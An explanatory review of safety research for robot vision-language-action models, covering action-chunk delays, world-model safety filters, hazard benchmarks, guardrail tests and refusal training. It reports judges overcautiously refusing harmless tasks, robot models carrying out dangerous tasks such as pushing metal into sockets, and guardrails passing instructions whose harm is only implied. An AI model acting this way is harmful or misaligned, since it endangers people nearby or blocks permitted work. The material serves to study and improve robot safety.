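An action chunk is the batch of commands that a VLA produces from a single view of the scene. Li and colleagues explain that chunks make movement smoother because the model replans less often. Chunks also slow the robot's reaction to anything that changes before the model replans.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, give a formula for this delay when the model plans the next chunk while the robot is still moving:

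Average reaction time = I + E / 2

I is the time the model takes to produce a chunk, and E is how long the robot follows each chunk before it switches to the next. The shortest reaction is I, when something happens just before the model takes in a new view. The longest is I + E, when it happens just after. With I at 0.1 seconds, the results are:

| Time spent on each chunk | Average reaction | Longest reaction | Distance at 1.5 m/s, longest case |
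|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 0.2 s | 0.30 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.35 s | 0.6 s | 0.90 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.60 s | 1.1 s | 1.65 m |

Frequent switching causes a different problem, because consecutive chunks may follow different strategies. If one takes the arm over an obstacle and the next takes it underneath, the arm jerks as it changes course. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with real-time chunking, in which the model generates the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The model freezes the movements that the robot will make before the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest to continue smoothly from them.

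The researchers tested the method on six tasks with two-armed robots, including lighting a candle with a match. Robots using the method worked just as fast with 0.2 seconds of added delay, while robots that paused between chunks slowed down. Another method, which averages overlapping chunks, made the robots shake so much that their protective stops triggered.

The model can't change movements once they are frozen. With the added delay, it froze about 16 commands, or 0.32 seconds of movement. If a person reaches in during that time, a separate filter or protective stop has to respond. Real-time chunking makes movement smooth, but it does not verify the frozen commands or attach a stopping manoeuvre to them.

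The new chunk may also start from an outdated position. *VLASH* (2025) corrects for this by using the robot's own commands to calculate where the robot will be when the chunk begins. It can't predict a person's position this way. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) found that real-time chunking can also narrow the range of movements a model produces, which could leave a safety check with fewer alternatives when it rejects the first proposal.

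Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens reaction time by changing how the model generates a chunk. Models such as π0.5 usually refine the whole chunk in about ten rounds before the robot can move. FASTER finishes the first movement in one round and sends it to the robot while the model refines the rest. On a consumer graphics card, this reduced average reaction time from 0.47 to 0.37 seconds for π0.5 and from 0.60 to 0.23 seconds for another model, X-VLA. But a check of the complete chunk would come too late for the first movement, as it does with streamed speech. Designers who want both speed and a look-ahead check could verify a stopping manoeuvre for the first movement and check the later movements while the robot carries out the first.

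### Foreseeing danger with a world model

Fail-safe planning needs a description of the danger in terms of positions and speeds, which is hard to write for a spill or a toppling stack of plates. A safeguard can also look for danger in advance by using a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) distinguishes states that are already failures from states that lead to failure whatever the robot does next. For example, a tipping vase hasn't broken yet, but the scene is already unsafe if the robot can't catch it in time. The paper's filter, LatentSafe, uses a world model to convert camera images into a compressed description of the scene, then estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure. It overrides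 the robot's usual controller only when necessary.

In one experiment, a robot had to lift a block without knocking over the others, from 50 different starting arrangements. Its usual controller had learned to lift the block even when this knocked others over, although training penalized knocking them over. With LatentSafe, the robot knocked over blocks far less often and still completed the task.

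Errors accumulate over a long prediction. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a 50-step prediction right only about 60% of the time. It may also be wrong about objects unlike any in its training data. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes filters that treat the model's uncertainty as a danger and keep the robot away from unfamiliar situations. This is sensible in a factory, where little changes, but homes are full of unfamiliar objects, and a household robot might stop too often to be useful. The filters also fail when the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

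### People who break the rules and tasks without a safe stop

Fail-safe planning avoids long predictions of exactly what people will do, but it still has to assume limits on what they can do. The method in the 2020 traffic study guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle causes no accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who runs into the road against a red light. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that when others break the rules, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision. For example, if the car brakes hard, a driver following too closely may hit it.

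Designers can assume worse behaviour from people, but the robot then needs more room. In the earlier example with checks every tenth of a second, assuming a child running at 3 metres per second instead of a person walking at 1.6 raises the required distance from 2.38 to 3.71 metres. A robot that kept this distance might hardly move in a busy corridor. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) reports a test of 18 people interacting with a simulated robot. The researchers had used simulated people to choose safeguard settings that let the robot reach its goal. They acknowledge that designers could make the safeguard safer with more cautious settings and data from real drivers.

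Stopping can sometimes be dangerous. A car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks traffic from the side, so the same paper adds a no-stop zone there. The car may then enter only if it has a safe way to clear the junction. Similarly, if a robot freezes while pouring boiling water, the water keeps flowing. Its stopping manoeuvre has to begin by tilting the kettle upright, and the robot should check that it has room to do this before it starts to pour.

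A robot can't safely pause some actions by holding its position, such as the throwing, catching and balancing in Black and colleagues' simulated tasks. It also can't take back an object it has thrown, so the look-ahead before a throw has to cover the whole flight, including anyone who could walk under the object.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that commits to a recovery manoeuvre only after verifying it, and monitors for hazards while the vehicle carries it out. If no manoeuvre passes, the vehicle brakes as a last resort. This braking does not have to pass the same check, so the vehicle may brake into a situation that nobody has verified as safe.

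## Training and testing robot models for hazards nobody mentioned

A look-ahead check can reject a dangerous plan only if something identifies the outcome as dangerous. A request to put a power bank on the cooktop doesn't mention any danger, and the arm moves much as it would to put it on a tray. A barrier function that measures distances would allow both movements. To avoid a fire, the robot's model has to identify the danger from the combination of the objects and the planned action. Researchers have started to test whether vision-language-action models do this.

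### The same movement in a safe and a dangerous task

*HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of paired simulated household tasks, called twins. Within each pair, the layout, starting positions and type of movement match, and only the meaning of the action differs. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe twin and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. In other dangerous twins, the robot pushes a metal utensil into a power strip, drops medicine into a drinking glass or throws a gold ring in the bin. The current version has 51 scenarios covering electrical, fire, chemical, food, privacy, property and personal hazards.

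A robot that fails to push a utensil into a socket may have recognised the danger, or it may have dropped the utensil. Pairing the task with a safe version helps distinguish these explanations by showing how often the robot can manage the movement at all.

Twins also show why task success is a poor measure by itself. In the dangerous version, the simulator records success when the harm is complete, so a developer who ranked models only by completed tasks would favor the model that most reliably completes harmful tasks, such as putting metal into a socket.

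Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs only on demonstrations of safe tasks. They then scheduled 150 safe and 150 dangerous runs of each task. The table shows their results averaged over the ten tasks in the main test. The last column counts dangerous runs that reached the position just before the irreversible step, such as a utensil at the opening of the socket. The researchers call this stage "commit", although a robot there could still back away.

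| Model | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed | Dangerous task reached the critical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

Relative to their skill, the four models are similar: each completed the dangerous tasks between 82% and 91% as often as the safe ones. OpenVLA-OFT looks about five times safer than π0, the predecessor of π0.5, if judged by the third column alone, but it could hardly do the safe tasks either.

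As π0 got better at safe tasks during training, it also got better at dangerous ones. On the six tasks for which Chen and colleagues published early results, its completion rate rose from 3% to 31% on safe tasks and from under 1% to 26% on dangerous ones. It had learned movements from safe examples and then used them wherever the instruction fitted, even when that was dangerous.

The last column is more worrying. In many dangerous runs, π0 carried out nearly the whole procedure and failed only because an object slipped or narrowly missed its target, so a better gripper would turn some of those failures into accidents.

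In one apparent exception, π0 put an egg in the microwave in 7% of runs and completed the safe version of the task in 18%. The lower rate might reflect caution, but an egg may also be harder to hold than the object in the safe version.

### Blocking actions without retraining the model

Chen and colleagues also built a Safety Option Layer, which works between a trained VLA and the robot without changing the VLA. Before the arm reaches the critical position, the layer either lets the VLA's action through or replaces it with a command to hold still, sometimes with the gripper open.

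In the simpler version, people write rules about pairs of properties, such as "no liquid near electrical devices" or "no sharp tools near vulnerable people". These rules blocked every hazard in the test and barely affected safe tasks. This result is a best case because the researchers chose the hazards and wrote the rules for them.

The other version uses a vision-language model as the judge. The model receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, and returns a risk score and a decision to allow or refuse. The larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught 83% of dangerous scenes and wrongly refused 14% of safe ones. It did well on electrical and privacy hazards but missed every property hazard, and it treated throwing away a gold ring or an identity card as acceptable. It was overcautious in scenes with flames or a baby, even when the task was harmless.

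The judge relied heavily on the wording. It caught 92% of dangerous scenes from the text alone, but also refused 25% of safe ones, and it caught only 24% of dangerous scenes from the image alone. The layer may therefore protect much less when a user points and asks the robot to put "this" over "there", because the words don't name the objects.

Each verdict from this judge takes about three seconds, so the layer requests one at the start of the task and another roughly every 20 control steps, applying the latest verdict in between. That can work for a power bank and a cooktop that are both in view from the start. But if a child puts a hand on the cooktop just after the judge has received its image, the robot keeps acting on a verdict based on an image without the child.

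The refusal movement must also be safe at the point where the robot makes it. Opening the gripper is harmless before the robot has picked anything up, but if the arm is holding a power bank over the cooktop, the power bank falls onto the heat. Chen and colleagues apply the layer mainly before the critical position, partly because later interventions can be physically unstable.

### Ordinary requests with a harmful purpose

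In HazardArena, the danger comes from the objects. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) studies requests in which the objects and the movement are ordinary and only the purpose is harmful. For example, turning on a stove is a normal chore unless someone wants to use it to burn a person or an animal.

The study paired each of five tasks in a simulated kitchen with different versions of a reason for doing it. One version stated the harmful aim outright, another stated as fact that harm would follow, and a third gave only circumstances from which a listener could infer the harm. A harmless reason of similar length was the control. The robot's task and the scene stayed the same across versions.

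Karne and Balaji ran the instructions through three guardrail models, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, each set to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages. Separately, π0.5 carried out 175 runs with each type of reason. Two people also judged a sample of the instructions without knowing the type of reason.

| Result | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
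| π0.5 completed the task | 97% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 flagged it | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard flagged it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard flagged it | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| People judged it harmful | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The purpose made no visible difference to π0.5, which produces only movements and cannot refuse in words. Where the harm was implied, the task was completed without a warning in 87% to 95% of runs, depending on the guardrail. Faster guardrails would not have helped, because these checked the complete instruction before the robot moved and still passed it.

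OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guardrail that reasons about a written policy, did little better. Around 70% of runs across the three harmful versions still ended with the task completed and no flag raised.

OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the 560 runs that included a reason. It failed even when the reason was harmless, so these failures don't show that it was safer. Its training had paired each task with one fixed instruction, and it couldn't handle the extra sentence.

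Karne and Balaji then reset the guardrails' thresholds using harmless robot instructions instead of chat. With false alarms at 1% to 3%, the guardrails still missed between 50% and 90% of the implied-harm runs. Most guardrails had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to miss fewer than half of those runs. At that rate, a household that gives its robot 50 instructions a day would see about five needless refusals.

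The human judges, however, mistook 10% of the harmless controls for harmful ones. With its threshold lowered to give about the same rate of false alarms, WildGuard let through only 13% of the implied-harm runs, so it distinguished the two roughly as well as people did. Llama Guard 3 did much worse, letting through 62% even at a lower threshold. WildGuard's score seems to contain useful information that is lost when the threshold is chosen for chat. A robot could respond to a weak suspicion by asking a question instead of refusing, which would make false alarms less disruptive.

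Monitoring the robot model's internal activity did not reliably detect implied harm. Karne and Balaji trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate harmful from harmless instructions using this activity. On PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 descends, the probe ranked an implied-harm instruction above a harmless one 99% of the time. On π0.5 this fell to about 79%, which suggests that robot training weakens the signal. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 97%, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary as well as intent.

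The study covers one simulated kitchen, five tasks and 51 reasons. Karne and Balaji suggest that guardrails should reason about what an action will cause. They add that a camera may not help, because the person or animal at risk may be out of sight. RoboGuard would also have difficulty because it never receives the user's words, so it cannot infer the purpose from them.

### Recognising danger in text, images and video

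Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can predict harm, mostly without moving a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first version, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions drawn from real scenes and hospital injury reports.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which is far smaller but has more careful human labels. Its 319 written scenarios also start from hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and assess whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

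GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the type of injury correctly in 92.3% of cases on average. They were less accurate at judging actions, and the best model was right about the effect of an action 74% of the time. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

The benchmark also has 164 images that each come with a physical limit for the robot, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms. The model must point to objects the robot can handle safely. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and errors were most common when the limit concerned what a particular gripper can hold.

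The video test is the most relevant to timing. It uses 287 computer-generated clips of five to ten seconds in which a safe situation turns dangerous. The model must identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could still prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the moment people had chosen by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of it.

An average error of this kind treats early and late answers alike, even though acting 0.75 seconds late lets the injury happen and acting 0.75 seconds early causes a needless interruption at worst. Jindal and colleagues found that Gemini tended to choose earlier moments than GPT-5, which is the safer error. The human reference times are also imprecise, because they kept clips on which the human answers had a standard deviation of up to a second, and the average of five such answers can easily be off by nearly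 half a second.

The question is also about a recorded clip, which may show how the accident unfolds. A robot in a kitchen has to decide before it sees how the accident ends, and early enough to allow for the model's computing time. So the result is better evidence that a model understands accidents than that it could prevent one.

Those models date from September 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports 91.3% accuracy at finding key moments in video, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This test is different and covers events such as when to stop pouring coffee, so the figure does not mean that the newer model is worse. The error is still large for some tasks. A robot that pours 50 millilitres a second and stops that late adds 48 millilitres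 too much.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes these gains as significant but gives no figures for them. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when somebody came close and let it resume only once the area was clear.

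*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This comes closer to testing behaviour, since a model that describes a hazard perfectly but starts the movement anyway would fail.

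Google does not present any of this as a replacement for conventional protection. In the model card, it tells users not to rely on ER 2 where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Training a robot to back away

HazardArena's results suggest that safe demonstrations alone do not teach a robot when to refuse. Chen and colleagues therefore created demonstrations of refusal, in which the arm begins the task, approaches the relevant area and then returns to its resting position before the critical point. They mixed these equally with ordinary demonstrations.

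Chen and colleagues compared this mixture with safe demonstrations alone on a real arm, using five groups of tasks. An experimenter watched video of each run and noted whether the arm completed the task, began the dangerous movement and then stalled, or never engaged. They treat a low completion rate as evidence of refusal only if the arm also rarely began the dangerous movement. Unlike the vision-language judge, refusal training adds no delay when the robot is working, but someone has to think of the hazards first, so a robot that has learned to keep utensils out of sockets may still put a power bank on a cooktop.

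SafeVLA, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The robot model practises, earns reward for completing tasks and incurs a cost for unsafe events. The training problem is:

Maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total safety cost] ≤ limit

E means the average over many runs. Methods of this type usually turn the limit into an adjustable penalty:

Training score = reward − λ × (safety cost − limit)

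If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily. If it is below the limit, λ falls and training gives more weight to reward. This improves on a fixed penalty, which a large enough task reward can always outweigh.

A limit on the average harm per run can allow rare, serious injuries. Suppose a knocked-over cup has a harm score of 1, a serious burn has a score of 100, and the average score per run can't exceed 1. A robot that knocks over one cup in every run meets the limit, and so does one that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and seriously burns someone in the hundredth. At 20 runs a day, the second robot would burn someone every five days. A designer could add a separate limit on the chance of a serious injury, or limit the average score of the worst 1% of runs, which is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

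Neither remedy works if the accident never happens in training. If a burn occurs once in 10,000 runs and the robot practises 2,000 times, there is about an 82% chance that it burns no one during practice, and the measured harm from burns is then zero.

Hu and colleagues raise the related objection that such training makes safety a soft objective and enforces no boundary once the robot is operating. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to fix this during training by estimating the region of states from which the robot can still stay safe. The model learns to complete the task inside that region and only to recover near its edge, so task reward can't compensate for danger there. Across five benchmarks, safety cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA and the task success rate was 0.13 higher, but the learned boundary still let some violations through.

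All these methods depend on what they count as unsafe. If the program counts only collisions, it will miss a power bank placed gently on a hot cooktop. ShieldVLA uses a vision-language model to score scenes for safety, which can cover many more hazards. But if that model misses the harm in throwing away a gold ring, as HazardArena's judge did, the robot won't learn to avoid it.

Practice is also risky, because the robot has to make mistakes to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict how unsafe possible movements would be, so that the robot model can learn from some mistakes without physically making them.

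### Scoring movement as well as words

A grader of text refusals reads the model's answer and decides whether it declined. This is a reasonable test for a chatbot, because all it does is answer. Some robots can also decline in words. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six language models control of robot arms and issued them four unsafe instructions. OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials.

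For a robot, though, the words and the movement can come apart. Suppose a planning model recognises the danger while a VLA is already carrying the power bank to the cooktop:

| Spoken reply | Movement | Score for the words alone | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't do that" | The arm finishes the task | Pass | The battery may catch fire |
| "I can't do that" | The arm freezes above the hot cooktop | Pass | The battery keeps heating |
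| None | The arm carries the battery back to the table | Fail | No harm |

In the first row, the refusal never cancels the movement commands. Even if the planner cancels them, the arm may keep following the last batch of commands, which can last half a second for π0.5. A test therefore has to record what the robot said and when and where the arm stopped.

Models often recognise a hazard but don't change their behaviour. The voice models in VoxSafeBench, similarly, could identify a child's voice and still answer as if to an adult. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes robot-control models that perceived hazards well but almost never rejected dangerous instructions. On SafeAgentBench, the source of RoboSafe's test instructions, models rejected only 5% to 10% of the dangerous instructions.

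A test that checks only the result of a task can also miss danger during it. For example, if the test checks only whether a knife ends up in a drawer, a robot can pass after swinging the knife past someone's face. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this gap between success and safety, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) scores safety throughout the movement.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. In the ASIMOV scenario with the pill, a robot that did nothing would leave the child in danger, so a fair test needs some cases where the robot should act quickly.

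Physical tests are also slow. HazardArena tested two versions of the model on the real arm, running each of 15 instructions 100 times per version, for a total of 3,000 runs. At two minutes a run, including resetting the table, that is 100 hours of work with a supervisor beside the emergency stop. A chatbot can answer 3,000 prompts in minutes. Li and colleagues note that the time needed for physical runs also limits training, and that a robot's mistakes during practice have physical consequences.

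Most researchers therefore use simulators, which leave out much of what makes a home dangerous. In Karne and Balaji's simulated kitchen, the people and animals at risk existed only in the instructions. HazardArena's simulated pours and grasps depend on contact thresholds that would not hold for a real hand or a wet handle.

Even the trials with a real arm had to use harmless stand-ins: a power strip disconnected from the mains, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin for a baby. These look almost the same to a camera, so the trials fairly test whether the model responds to how things look. They can't show whether a robot would notice heat or the smell of gas, or how it would respond if a baby grabbed at what it was holding.
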